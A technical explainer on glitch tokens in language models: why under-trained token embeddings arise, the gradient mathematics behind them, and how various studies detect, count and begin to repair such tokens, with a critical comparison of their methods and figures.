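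Finke also found that the models recognised a phrase more often if it had more search hits on GitHub, a site where programmers share code (the rank correlation was 0.448). Some projects there are spam, and others list phrases for moderators to block. As Finke points out, the recognised phrases may be more common everywhere online, so the correlation is only weak evidence that OpenAI took them from GitHub.

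Spam in a vocabulary is not always under-trained. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) reports groups of objectionable words in Qwen2.5-1.5B that seem to have occurred so often in training that they strongly affected the model's weights.

### Different text at the two stages

If a mismatch between the two stages causes under-trained tokens, the same vocabulary should have more of them in a model trained on different text. Land and Bartolo could check this because developers often reuse each other's vocabularies. For each model, they tested the most suspicious 2% of tokens and counted a token as under-trained if the model gave it less than a 1% probability in every prompt that asked the model to repeat it.

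Two sizes of GPT-2 had 49 and 67 confirmed glitch tokens. GPT-J and Phi-2, which use GPT-2's vocabulary but were trained on other text, had 200 and 103. " SolidGoldMagikarp" was a confirmed glitch token in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2.

The developers of GPT-NeoX built its vocabulary from the Pile, the same text on which they trained the model, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 under-trained tokens there. They found 14 in Pythia 6.7B, a related model. OLMo 7B is about the same size as Pythia and uses almost the same vocabulary, but its developers trained it on different text, and it had 178. The models also differ in how training treats the embeddings of unused tokens, so the text may not account for the entire gap. But the previous vocabulary shows the same pattern, and the treatment of unused tokens seems unlikely to explain a twelvefold difference by itself.

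Training the tokenizer and the model on the same text doesn't eliminate every under-trained token. GPT-NeoX still has a few, including "FFIRMED" and " affidav", which look like ordinary merge leftovers. The two texts can also differ if developers process the same documents differently. The Chinese-English model Yi has tokens such as "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly", probably because a program misread the code for a new line, "\n", and left the "n" attached to the next word.

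Apart from the reserved entries, developers left these tokens untrained by accident. The program that built the vocabulary counted strings in whatever text it was given, and a Reddit username or a misspelled placeholder appeared often enough to be included. The developers then trained the model on text where that string hardly appeared, or where the tokenizer encoded it as part of a longer token.

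## What an untrained embedding does inside the model

Training changes some of a token's numbers even if the token never appears in the text. Most large models store two lists of numbers for each token. The input embedding E_i represents the token when it occurs in a prompt, and the output vector w_i determines how readily the model writes it. If h stands for the numbers at the final position after the last layer, the score of token i is

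z_i = h · w_i

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding the results, so a token scores highly when its output vector points the same way as h. Some models, including GPT-2, use the same vector for a token's input and output.

### Two gradients

At each position in the training text, the model gives every token a probability of coming next. The loss, L = −log p_y, is large when the model gave little probability to y, the token that came next. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would raise the loss fastest, and each training step moves them the opposite way.

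An input embedding affects the loss only where its token occurs. If e_t is the embedding that enters the model at position t, then

∂L/∂E_i = Σ ∂L/∂e_t, over all positions t that hold token i

The sum has no terms for a token that never occurs, so the gradient is zero. Only weight decay, which shrinks the embedding slightly at each training step, can then change it. If weight decay removes 0.003% per step, about 5% of the original length remains after 100,000 steps. Without weight decay, the embedding keeps its random initial value. Either way, it keeps its random initial direction, and the later layers have not been trained to respond to it.

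Land and Bartolo found that the embeddings of unseen tokens are close to zero in some open models, such as OLMo v1.7, but not in others. The developers of OLMo v1 didn't apply weight decay to embeddings, and those of GPT-NeoX and Pythia applied it only to tokens in use, so the embeddings of unseen tokens don't shrink to zero in these models.

The output vector has a different gradient. Differentiating the loss with respect to the score z_i gives p_i − 1[i = y], where 1[i = y] is 1 for the right token and 0 for all others. Since z_i = h · w_i,

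∂L/∂w_i = (p_i − 1[i = y]) h

For the right token, the bracket is negative, so training moves its output vector towards h. For every other token, the bracket is p_i, which is positive, so training moves the vector away from h. An unseen token is never the right answer, so every prediction moves its output vector away from h.

These formulas hold for any model with separate lists and ordinary training. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, measured the difference by training existing models further on Korean text. In five models with separate lists, between 34.8% and 51.2% of the numbers in the input embeddings never received a gradient, while every number in the output vectors did. The share was 36.59% in each of three Pythia models that use the same tokenizer, as expected if it depends only on which tokens the text contains.

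### How strong the push is

Under plain gradient descent, the update to an unseen token is proportional to p_i, the probability the model assigns to it, so the update shrinks as the token becomes less probable. Most developers instead use Adam, which divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's recent size. As a result, a tiny gradient that always points the same way can change a weight about as much as a large one.

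*Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) works out an extreme case in which training uses only the sign of the gradient and the model has one adjustable score per token. An unseen token's score then falls by the learning rate at every step, so with a learning rate of 0.001 it falls by 100 points in 100,000 steps. Plain gradient descent with the same learning rate and number of steps would lower it by about 0.002 if the token started with an equal share of the probability among 50,257 tokens and the other scores stayed fixed. Other rare tokens' scores also fall in Kar's case, so the unseen token doesn't end up 100 points behind them.

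Kar also shows that tokens which do appear, but rarely, can end up less probable than their frequency warrants. For RMSProp, a close relative of Adam, and a token that appears at regular intervals, the model's probability divided by the true frequency approaches

κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1))

where κ is the gap between appearances divided by the number of steps over which the method averages past gradients. The ratio is 0.77 at κ = 1 and 0.03 at κ = 10. When appearances were random, Kar's simulations gave an even larger bias at high κ. With batches of 4,096 tokens and a common setting, κ exceeds 10 for tokens rarer than about one in 800,000. Developers of large models use batches of millions of tokens, which makes that cutoff far lower, so the effect should matter mainly for extremely rare tokens.

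Han and colleagues provide the best evidence that the drift does harm. Training on Korean made their models worse at English and other material they had learned before. Freezing the output numbers with the smallest gradients prevented 31% to 51% of this loss in five of six models, and the models learned Korean just as well. Freezing the corresponding input numbers made almost no difference. These tokens were missing from the Korean text, but the models had already learned them, so further training can apparently weaken tokens that a model once handled well.

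### When one list does both jobs

*Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (2016) explains that when a model uses the same embeddings for input and output, each embedding receives the sum of the input and output gradients. For a token that never appears in training, the input gradient is zero, but the embedding still receives the output gradient at every step. When the token appears in a prompt, the model therefore receives an embedding that training has adjusted only to keep the token out of its replies.

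*Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) found that when a model uses one list of vectors for both input and output, the output role shapes the vocabulary as a whole more than the input role does. The researchers compared two versions of OLMo-1B, one with a shared list and one with separate lists. After they aligned the lists with the best-fitting linear transformation, the shared list had a similarity of 0.719 to the separate output vectors and 0.525 to the separate input embeddings, where 1 means the same direction. The two versions had different training data, but a comparison of GPT-Neo with Pythia showed the same pattern (0.637 against 0.507). The imbalance shrank when the researchers strengthened the input gradients during training, which supports their explanation that output gradients dominate early on.

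### A token the model cannot repeat

Suppose a model has only four tokens and two numbers per vector. One token, " glim", never appeared in training. A user asks the model to repeat " glim", and the earlier layers work perfectly, producing a vector h = (1, 1) that points in exactly the same direction as the token's output vector.

| Token | Output vector | Score | Probability at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
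| " apple" | (4, 0) | 4 | 46.8% |
| " river" | (0, 4) | 4 | 46.8% |
| " glim" | (1, 1) | 2 | 6.3% |
| " stone" | (−4, −4) | −8 | 0.0003% |

The model writes " apple" or " river". With a stronger signal, h = (2, 2), the probability of " glim" falls further, to 0.9%. If training had given " glim" the vector (3, 3), it would have scored 6 with the original h and had a probability of 79%.

No other h would give " glim" a higher score than all three other tokens. Its vector lies inside the triangle formed by theirs, so it is a weighted average of them (5/12, 5/12 and 1/6). Its score is the same weighted average of their scores, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it, so no prompt can make the model write " glim" at temperature zero.

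The LessWrong post *explaining solidgoldmagikarp by looking at it from random* proposes a general form of this argument as an explanation of the original glitch tokens. It reports a test on GPT-J's embeddings that drew 3 million random directions in place of h and recorded which token scored highest for each. Of the 50,257 tokens, 510 never scored highest, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and 84 others from the list of 133 weird tokens. In a control with random embeddings, every token scored highest at least 16 times.

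That striking overlap doesn't show that GPT-J can't write these tokens. The first 93 tokens in the vocabulary are ordinary letters, digits and punctuation marks, and 72 of them never won either, though GPT-J writes those routinely. Random directions evidently miss many tokens that the model produces. The post also treats the embeddings as output vectors, which is correct for GPT-2, but Land and Bartolo list GPT-J as having separate input and output vectors, so the test may have used the wrong ones.

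A token can be outscored by another even if its vector doesn't lie inside the others. In the smallest GPT-2, some tokens' output vectors score higher with another token's vector than with themselves. In the example, the vector for " glim" scores 2 with itself and 4 with the vector for " apple". So an h that points in the same direction as the intended token's vector can produce a different token, much as ChatGPT wrote "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp".

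The example also assumes that the model has recognised the token in the prompt, which is unlikely if the token's input embedding is untrained. Recognising a token in the input and producing it as output can fail independently. Land and Bartolo found that the Jamba model never gave a marker that opens a text more than about a one-in-100-million chance of being the next token. The marker had clearly occurred in training, but presumably only as part of the input.

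### Near the average in one model, far from it in another

Geometry partly explains why the same few tokens kept appearing at the centres of Rumbelow and Watkins's groups. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, so if most embeddings lie at distance r from the overall average, they are about 1.4r from one another. A token at the average is only r from each of them.

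In GPT-J, the 28 tokens nearest the average embedding, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", all lie between 0.0618 and 0.0642 from it, so no two of them can be more than 0.13 apart. Training could have produced this cluster by leaving the embeddings of unseen tokens at small starting values, or shrinking them, while the trained embeddings spread out in many directions and roughly cancelled out in the average. Shrinking can't explain every case, because Rumbelow and Watkins's first guess, that the strange tokens were simply those with the shortest embeddings, turned out to be wrong.

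The two GPT-2 models use a shared list, so unseen tokens can't have stayed where they started. They have instead received nearly the same push at every step, because h is the same for all of them at each prediction. Land and Bartolo expect such tokens to end up with a common direction in the output list, which they use for detection. The figures that Rumbelow and Watkins published fit this idea, although the position of the cluster differs:

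| | Smallest GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of a typical token from the average | 3.39 | 1.84 |
| Distance of the main cluster of strange tokens | about 1.53 | about 3.33 |
| Tokens at the opposite extreme | "SPONSORED", "soDeliveryDate" | " It", " That" |

Even within the smallest GPT-2, some glitch tokens are far from the average embedding. "soDeliveryDate" and "inventoryQuantity", both on the list of weird tokens, are among the farthest.

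Adam can move the average output vector. The brackets in the output gradient always sum to zero across the vocabulary, so under plain gradient descent the updates cancel and the average doesn't move. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) points out that under Adam they need not cancel. In a small test by Kar, the average moved by 0.66 under Adam and by less than a trillionth under plain gradient descent. Moving every output vector by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities, but in a model with a shared list for input and output, it does change the input vectors.

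Nobody has explained why the two GPT-2 models differ. One possibility is that the model can't output a token whose embedding is either near the average or far from it. Near the average, other tokens score higher whatever direction h points. Far from the average, the token would score highest only if h pointed toward it, and the model may never produce such an h. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested different starting values as another explanation.

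### Attention and activations in later layers

In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied what glitch tokens do inside a model. They asked Llama 2, an open model with 32 layers, to repeat each of its 32,000 tokens at temperature zero, and counted the 6,425 it got wrong as glitch tokens. They then compared how the model processed these and an equal number of normal tokens when given the same request.

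In every layer, they recorded the attention weights, which determine how much one position draws on each earlier position, and the activations from the part of the layer that processes each position separately. For normal tokens, most attention weights were low and the activations formed a dense cluster. For glitch tokens, the weights were distributed more irregularly and the activations were widely scattered. The difference was largest in layers 19 to 31, near the output.

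Zhang and colleagues found similar differences in two other models. In Qwen, the attention weights they plotted were mostly between 0 and 0.2 for normal tokens and between 0.8 and 1 for glitch tokens. In Mistral, they were around 0.5 for normal tokens and 0.7 for glitch tokens. Glitch tokens had higher weights in both models, but the normal range differed, so no single attention value identifies glitch tokens in every model.

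The researchers conclude that the disturbance grows as it passes through the layers. This is plausible, but they had sorted the tokens by whether the model's answer was right. The model forms its answer in the last layers, so any group of right replies would differ somewhat from any group of wrong ones there. Adjusting the activations corrected about half of the glitch tokens across five models, which is better evidence that the activations matter.

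Most of the 6,425 tokens probably received some training. In the base version of Llama 2, Land and Bartolo confirmed only 20 under-trained tokens, though they used a much stricter test and applied it only to the most suspicious 2% of tokens. Newer models also fail on far more tokens than their training could have missed entirely. Tang and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B failed at least one of their three tests on 11.86% of its vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues' measurements therefore describe tokens that a model fails to repeat for any reason, not the specific effect of an untrained embedding.

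### Too little training and too much

*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* examines only the output vectors, without running the model. It uses singular value decomposition, which rewrites the whole list in terms of a set of perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly they affect the scores. Each token then gets a total:

score(v) = Σ_k S_k |U_vk|

S_k is the strength of direction k and U_vk is the token's share in it. If the total is low, the token has a short output vector, so its score stays near zero whatever h is.

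In gpt-oss-120b, the average total is 9.95. Reserved entries scored about 0.63. A group of Chinese gambling phrases and a token that Chinese, Japanese and Korean users already knew as a glitch token scored about 0.87. These low totals don't conflict with Finke's earlier finding that many spam tokens in gpt-oss have unusually long embeddings, because his figures come from the input list. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, many tokens have almost exactly the same minimum total, about 3.01, which fits the prediction that training treats all unseen tokens nearly alike.

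The strongest directions point to the opposite problem, vocabulary that training has emphasised too much. In Gemma 2, two of them favour English words spelled with the long "ſ" used in print before the nineteenth century, such as "itſelf". The objectionable words in Qwen also appear among the strong directions, in both the base model and the assistant made from it. Tokens that look like junk in a vocabulary can therefore include rare ones that had too little influence on the weights and offensive ones that had a great deal.

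Low totals are less conclusive for individual tokens. Qwen's lowest group includes the Thai words for "that" and "have", and Gemma's includes single letters and other basic characters. The analysis doesn't test whether the models mishandle these tokens.

### Different replies at temperature zero

In the " glim" example, " apple" and " river" tie at exactly 4, so the smallest error decides which one the model writes. Rounding causes such errors, and they can depend on the order in which a machine adds numbers. For example, a machine that keeps three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

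In a language model, the order of the arithmetic can depend on how busy the server is. If rounding turns h from (1, 1) into (1.001, 0.999), " apple" scores 4.004 and " river" scores 3.996. If the rounding errors go the other way, " river" scores higher. The model continues from whichever word it chose, so a difference in the third decimal place can produce an entirely different reply.

The replies Thinking Machines compared for an ordinary prompt were identical for the first 102 tokens, but davinci-instruct-beta's two replies to " guiActiveUn", one about a robot and the other about a banana, diverged at the third word.

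Such an early split fits Rumbelow and Watkins's guess that glitch tokens leave the top choices almost tied. But they didn't show that the top scores were close or that the order of addition had changed.

### What outsiders can't check

The gradient formulas should also apply to closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, if their developers train them in the usual way. But outsiders don't know whether a given token was absent from the training text, whether the model uses one list or two, or how the developer applied weight decay. Without those facts, they can't tell whether an unseen token's input embedding is near zero, at its starting value or somewhere else.

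Land and Bartolo took tokens that were under-trained in open models and tried them on OpenAI models with the same vocabulary. Every model they tested that was older than GPT-4o mishandled many of them. This indirect evidence makes it likely that under-training is the cause in those models too, but it doesn't explain the particular replies. OpenAI never published GPT-3's embeddings, so we can only guess why " SolidGoldMagikarp" became "distribute".

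## Finding glitch tokens and counting them

Rumbelow and Watkins found their 374 glitch tokens by having two models repeat each token in the vocabulary. A full search takes hours of computing, so later researchers have looked for signs that narrow the search. They have also used different tests to decide which tokens count, which is partly why their figures range from less than 0.1% of a vocabulary to about 20%.

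### Unusual embeddings

Land and Bartolo search a model's weights for signs that a token received little training. They first remove tokens that hold only part of a character and tokens that the tokenizer never produces, because a prompt can't test either kind properly. To find tokens that the tokenizer never produces, they turn each token into text, run the tokenizer on that text, and drop the token if the tokenizer returns a different ID.

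Each remaining token then gets a score. In a model with separate input and output lists, the score is simply the length of the token's input embedding. In a model with a shared list, Land and Bartolo start from a few tokens that training almost certainly missed, such as reserved entries, and average their vectors to get a reference vector u. The score of token i is its cosine distance from u:

C_i = 1 − (w_i · u) / (|w_i| |u|)

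The distance is 0 if the token's vector w_i points the same way as u and 1 if the two are perpendicular. A low score is suspicious under either method.

Land and Bartolo test whether a model can repeat the most suspicious 2% of tokens, using three prompts that make the task as easy as possible. One shows 19 examples of a device returning the token unchanged and asks for the next. Another asks an assistant what the token means, after an example in which the answer starts by repeating the phrase. The last is just the token over and over. The model writes three tokens after each prompt, and Land and Bartolo check the highest probability that the right token reaches at any point against their limit of 1%.

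For OLMo v1.7, whose developers could supply counts of how often each token occurred in training, the shortcut's scores closely followed those counts. Testing all 49,575 eligible tokens confirmed 191 as under-trained, and 175 of these (about 92%) could be found by testing only the top 2%.

In most models, the confirmed tokens make up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. Jamba is far below that range, with 6 tokens out of 65,536, and Qwen1.5 32B is above it, with 2,450 out of 151,646. In Qwen, 83% of the tested tokens failed, so there were probably more beyond the 2% limit.

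The method needs the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for closed models. For those, Land and Bartolo put likely glitch tokens into a list of passwords in a Python program and asked the model to reformat the list, one password per line, without changing any of them. For Claude 2, they picked long tokens contained in even longer ones, such as "CandidateFaciNum" in "iCandidateFaciNum". Some of these caused errors in Claude 2.1, but none affected the Claude 3 models, which seem to use a different tokenizer. A test like this can show that a closed model has glitch tokens, but not how many.

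### Clusters of glitch tokens

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, used the fact that glitch tokens tend to lie close together in embedding space to find them. They first tested seven models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, which use three vocabularies totaling 182,517 tokens. They asked each model to repeat each token, spell it with hyphens and give its length. They counted a token as a glitch token if the model failed any of these tasks on it, and collected 7,895.

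Their detector, GlitchHunter, avoids testing every token:

1. It links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours, with stronger links between closer tokens.
2. A clustering algorithm divides this network into groups with strong links inside them.
3. GlitchHunter tests 5% of the tokens in each group and keeps the groups where it finds glitch tokens.
4. It builds a new network from the tokens it kept and repeats the process until no more groups drop out.

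On eight open models, an average of 99.44% of the tokens GlitchHunter reported were glitch tokens (its precision). It found 63.20% of all the glitch tokens in the vocabulary (its recall), ranging from 45% in ChatGLM-6B to 80% in Vicuna-13B. A search took between 41 minutes and about two hours, compared with four to eleven hours for a full test. GlitchHunter probably misses some glitch tokens because it tests only a sample of each group. In a group of 40 tokens, it tests only two, so it can easily overlook a few glitch tokens among normal ones.

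The recall figures may not be reliable. One of Li and colleagues' comparison methods picked half of each vocabulary at random, which should capture about half of the glitch tokens. They report that it captured 39% on average and less than 41% for every model.

The way Li and colleagues tested punctuation is also a problem. Nearly half of GPT-4's glitch tokens contain no letters, and the prompts put each token between single quotation marks. One of these tokens is a single quotation mark, a comma and a line break. When they asked GPT-4 to spell it, the model replied that the string was empty. This was a sensible answer, because the token's own quotation mark closes the quotation as soon as it opens. Land and Bartolo varied the quotation marks and spaces in their prompts to avoid this kind of mistake.

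### Signals from inside the model

The attention weights and activations described in the previous section can also serve to detect glitch tokens. Zhang and colleagues label a small sample of tokens by asking the model to repeat them, record what happens in its layers, and train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier then sorts the rest of the vocabulary. Its average F1 score on five open models was 0.86. F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number:

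F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

GlitchHunter's average precision and recall would give an F1 of about 0.77, but the two teams used different models and tests, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues report that their method took about 40% less time than earlier ones.

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, look for tokens that make the model uncertain. They ask the model to repeat a token t and write the start of its answer for it, up to the opening quotation mark, so that t should come next. They then measure the entropy of the model's prediction:

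H(t) = −Σ p(v) log p(v), over all tokens v in the vocabulary

The entropy is close to 0 when the model gives one token nearly all the probability, and about 6.9 when it splits the probability equally among 1,000 tokens.

Calculating this for every token would be slow, so GlitchMiner moves through the vocabulary in small steps. It starts at a token c, by default the one with the shortest embedding, and uses the gradient to estimate the entropy of the 32 nearest untested tokens:

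H(t) ≈ H(c) + ∇H(c) · (E_t − E_c)

E_t and E_c are the embeddings of the two tokens. The estimate works only over short distances, so the search stays local. GlitchMiner tests the eight tokens with the highest estimates, moves to the one with the highest measured entropy, and starts again from there. A token counts as a glitch token only if the model's top choice is wrong in all three versions of the repetition prompt.

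Wu and colleagues let each method test 2,000 tokens in each of ten models. GlitchMiner found an average of 980 glitch tokens per model, Land and Bartolo's method 886, and GlitchHunter 83. GlitchMiner's lead over Land and Bartolo's method came mostly from certain models. In Llama 2, GlitchMiner found 532 and Land and Bartolo's method found 186, but in Qwen2.5 Land and Bartolo's method was slightly ahead, 1,893 to 1,839. GlitchHunter found so few partly because the test favors methods that rank tokens from most to least suspicious, whereas GlitchHunter sorts them into groups.

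This comparison shows which method finds glitch tokens fastest, but not how many it misses. In Qwen2.5, all of the first 1,000 tokens that GlitchMiner tested were glitch tokens, so the search was far from finding them all. Searching by entropy may also miss the tokens that cause the most consistent errors, because a model may have low entropy when it confidently replaces one word with another, as ChatGPT did with "distribute".

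### Three tests for every token

In *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (2026), Tang, Qi and colleagues introduced GlitchQuiz, a set of tests inspired by how people learn a language. They report that it detects glitch tokens more completely than earlier methods. They informed nine model providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, of their findings.

For *GlitchPatch*, Tang and colleagues ran the three GlitchQuiz tasks on every token in ten open models at temperature zero. The tasks resemble those of Li and colleagues:

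| Task | Request | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Repeat the string | Exactly the same bytes |
| Spelling | Spell the string character by character | All characters in the right order |
| Length | Count the characters | The right number |

A token counts as a glitch token after a single wrong reply. If a token holds only part of a character and can't be turned into text, the model has to list and count the token's bytes, which few users would ask for.

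By this standard, Qwen3.8-27B has the lowest share of glitch tokens among the ten models, at 11.86%, and Mistral-7B has the highest, at 19.50%. Testing all 248,320 of Qwen's tokens takes almost 745,000 prompts. Unlike GlitchHunter, a full test can't overlook a token, so its value depends on whether the three tasks correctly identify glitch tokens.

### Why the counts differ

Four teams have tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Land and Bartolo used the base model, and the other three teams used the chat model. GlitchHunter found 1,494 glitch tokens, which were 65% of the total, and the figure for Li and colleagues is calculated from that result.

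| Study | What counts as a glitch token | Number | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | Probability below 1% in all three prompts (639 tokens tested) | 20 | 0.06% |
| Wu and colleagues | Wrong top choice in all three prompts (2,000 tokens tested) | 532 | 1.7% |
| Li and colleagues | Failure in repetition, spelling or length | about 2,300 | 7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Failure to repeat the token after one request | 6,425 | 20% |

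Zhang and colleagues used one task but counted almost three times as many glitch tokens as Li and colleagues, who used three tasks. The wording of the prompts probably explains much of the difference. Li and colleagues gave the model three worked examples and wrote the start of its answer, "Of course! Here is the repeated string". Zhang and colleagues just asked it to repeat the token and return it, so a reply could go wrong in more ways.

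The count also depends on the choice of tasks. Tang and colleagues recalculated their results without the length task, and then with the repetition task alone. The table shows the share of the vocabulary that fails under each definition, and how many of the tokens in the full count fail only the length task.

| Model | Repetition only | Repetition or spelling | Any of the three | Fail only on length |
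|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.8% | 9.5% | 11.9% | 19.5% of glitch tokens |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.8% | 10.5% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.1% | 12.9% | 17.2% | 24.7% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 9.0% | 13.4% | 18.4% | 27.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 9.6% | 13.8% | 19.5% | 29.5% |

In all ten models, 15% to 29% of the glitch tokens fail only the character count. These are the least worrying cases, because someone who asks about a product rarely needs to know how many letters its name has. They also exaggerate the differences between models. Mistral's share of glitch tokens is 7.6 percentage points higher than Qwen's when all three tasks are counted, but only 2.8 points higher when only repetition is counted.

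Even without spelling and length, these figures are far above Land and Bartolo's. Llama-3.1-8B can't repeat 9.1% of its vocabulary, but Land and Bartolo confirmed only 556 tokens, or 0.4%, in the previous version, Llama 3 8B. Their 2% limit doesn't seem to be the reason, since testing the whole vocabulary of OLMo added only 16 tokens. Most of the gap probably comes from how badly a model has to fail for a token to count. Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 30% and a similar-looking one 60%. At temperature zero it writes the wrong one and fails the repetition task, but Land and Bartolo would not count this token because 30% is well above their 1% limit.

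Requiring an exact match can also be too strict. Land and Bartolo noticed that models often drop a space at the start of a string, even with normal tokens, which makes the reply fail the test. This can't be happening with most tokens, though, or far more than a tenth of the vocabulary would fail.

Few of the tokens on the longer lists make a model fail every time. Tang and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B twelve more prompts for each of its 29,451 glitch tokens, four for each kind of task. Some asked the model to pick the string out of a list, spell it backwards or say whether its length fell within a range. The model failed all twelve prompts for only about 0.1% of the tokens, or roughly 30. It could have passed some prompts by guessing, but the result still suggests that it can handle most of its glitch tokens some of the time.

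Land and Bartolo's count is therefore the better estimate of how many tokens a model has barely learned. The three-task count better measures how often a model mishandles an isolated string, whatever the cause.

### One vocabulary, different models

Two models with the same vocabulary can have different glitch tokens, as GPT-2 and GPT-J do. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B share a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, but Tang and colleagues found 22,026 glitch tokens in the smaller model and 15,878 in the larger one.

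Half of this difference comes from tokens that fail only the length task (5,447 in the smaller model and 2,390 in the larger one). The larger model may just be better at counting. But there are also fewer tokens that it fails to repeat, 10,049 against 11,733, which is hard to explain by better counting.

A larger model doesn't always have fewer under-trained tokens. Land and Bartolo's counts for models that share a vocabulary go both ways:

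| Smaller model | Confirmed tokens | Larger model | Confirmed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 3,161 | Gemma 7B | 800 |
| Command R | 306 | Command R+ | 75 |
| Llama 3 8B | 556 | Llama 3 70B | 462 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20 | Llama 2 70B | 32 |

The models in a pair can differ in their training as well as their size, so these numbers don't isolate the effect of size.

Models that share a vocabulary can also differ in which tokens are glitch tokens. Li and colleagues found that the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 had 1,070 glitch tokens in common, an overlap of only 34%. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had 1,827 in common, an overlap of 65%. A list of glitch tokens from one model is a good starting point for testing related models, but each model still needs its own test.

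### Trouble in ordinary tasks

Few people need a chatbot to repeat a single string, so Tang and colleagues also tested glitch tokens in three more realistic tasks. They randomly sampled 2,000 of the glitch tokens detected in each of five models: Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma-4-E4B and GLM-4.7.

| Task | What the model had to do | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Entity questions | Answer a question about something whose name contains the token | 43.7% |
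| Copying | Copy a sentence of 15 to 25 tokens exactly | 39.5% |
| Code completion | Finish a function that uses the token as a name | 52.6% |

Another model, GPT-5.6-Terra, judged whether the answers to the entity questions were relevant, and it agreed with human judges on 94% of a sample of 50.

For 70.7% of the tokens, the model failed at least one of the three tasks. This share ranged from 67.4% for Llama-3.1-70B to 74.6% for Gemma-4-E4B. The share of replies that were wrong was lower, at 54.8%.

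The failures were concentrated in certain tokens. If failures on the three tasks had been independent, about 9% of tokens would have passed all three (0.437 × 0.395 × 0.526), but 29.3% did. Something about particular strings therefore makes them likely to fail in several settings.

The cause may not be a badly learned token. The tokens often come from obscure names, and a model may know little about an obscure name however the tokenizer splits it. Tang and colleagues report no results for normal tokens in these tasks, so it isn't clear how much worse than usual 45.2% is. Splitting the same text into ordinary tokens where possible raised the average to 67.8%, so the tokens cause at least part of the problem.

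### How often people meet them

Li and colleagues came closest to measuring how common glitch tokens are in use. They searched three datasets that developers use to train chatbots: Alpaca's instructions and answers, and two collections of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. Glitch tokens made up 0.94% to 6.68% of the text, depending on the model and the dataset.

The list contains many ordinary tokens. About 4.9% of Vicuna-13B's vocabulary counted as glitch tokens, and they made up 3.7% to 6.7% of the text, so they were about as common as other tokens. If every occurrence caused a failure, chatbots would hardly be usable. One of these tokens is "doesn", the first part of "doesn't", which Vicuna spelled as "h-y-p-e-r-i-o-n". GPT-3.5's list includes "hierarchy" because the model misspelled it. People rarely ask a chatbot to spell either word, so they can use both in conversation without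 running into these failures.

Tang and colleagues found far fewer glitch tokens in four standard tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. Across their ten models, an average of 1.9% of the questions contained a glitch token. If 2% of the tokens in the questions were glitch tokens, scattered at random, about 87% of 100-token questions would contain at least one. The two teams studied different texts and mostly different models, but such a large gap suggests that Li and colleagues' lists contain many more everyday tokens.

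How often glitch tokens appear also depends on the type of text. They appeared in 7.6% of the programming problems but only 0.6% of the school mathematics problems. Programmers probably meet them more often than most people, since many glitch tokens come from code.

A glitch token in a question seldom affected the answer. Tang and colleagues could replace the glitch tokens with ordinary ones in 489 of 31,640 attempts, counting each model's attempt at a question separately. After the replacement, five wrong answers became right and two right answers became wrong. Glitch tokens may therefore have caused about one wrong answer in every 6,300 attempts, though some of the five corrections could be due to chance, as the two changes in the other direction probably were.

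This estimate is probably too low for some users. Test questions are mostly clean English or short programs, and their answers rarely depend on one odd string. People also paste in log files, product codes, usernames and text in many languages, and may need the model to copy every character correctly. In such work, the failure rate could be closer to that of the copying task, where the models got more than half of the sentences wrong.

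None of these studies used a representative sample of requests to a working product. To measure how often glitch tokens cause failures in practice, a provider could search its logs for requests that contain a known glitch token. It could then run each request several times as written and several times with the same text split into ordinary tokens, and compare the failure rates. Providers have the logs and models to do this, but outside researchers can only estimate the rate from public text and open models.

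## Repairing glitch tokens

The simplest way to repair glitch tokens is to train the finished model on them, but this can damage the rest of the model. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 3,000 requests to repeat something, each with the right reply. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 45.3% to 22.9%, which is about what guessing would give. Its first-try success rate on a set of programming problems fell from 12.9% to 0.9%. The damage was smaller in *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026), where the same model's MMLU score fell from 46.4% to 42.3% after it was trained on its glitch tokens.

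Four published methods avoid retraining the whole model. GlitchPatch changes the token IDs before the model reads them, GlitchEdit changes the embeddings, and GlitchProber and GlitchCleaner change what happens in the later layers.

### Repairs inside the model

GlitchProber, by Zhang and colleagues, corrects activations while the model runs. It first records activations for a sample of normal tokens and identifies neurons (single positions in a layer's list of numbers) that are active for more than 99% of those tokens or inactive for all of them. When a known glitch token appears in a prompt, GlitchProber adds a constant to the activations of neurons that should be active and divides the activations of those that should be inactive by another constant. It calculates both constants from the average difference in activations between normal and glitch tokens.

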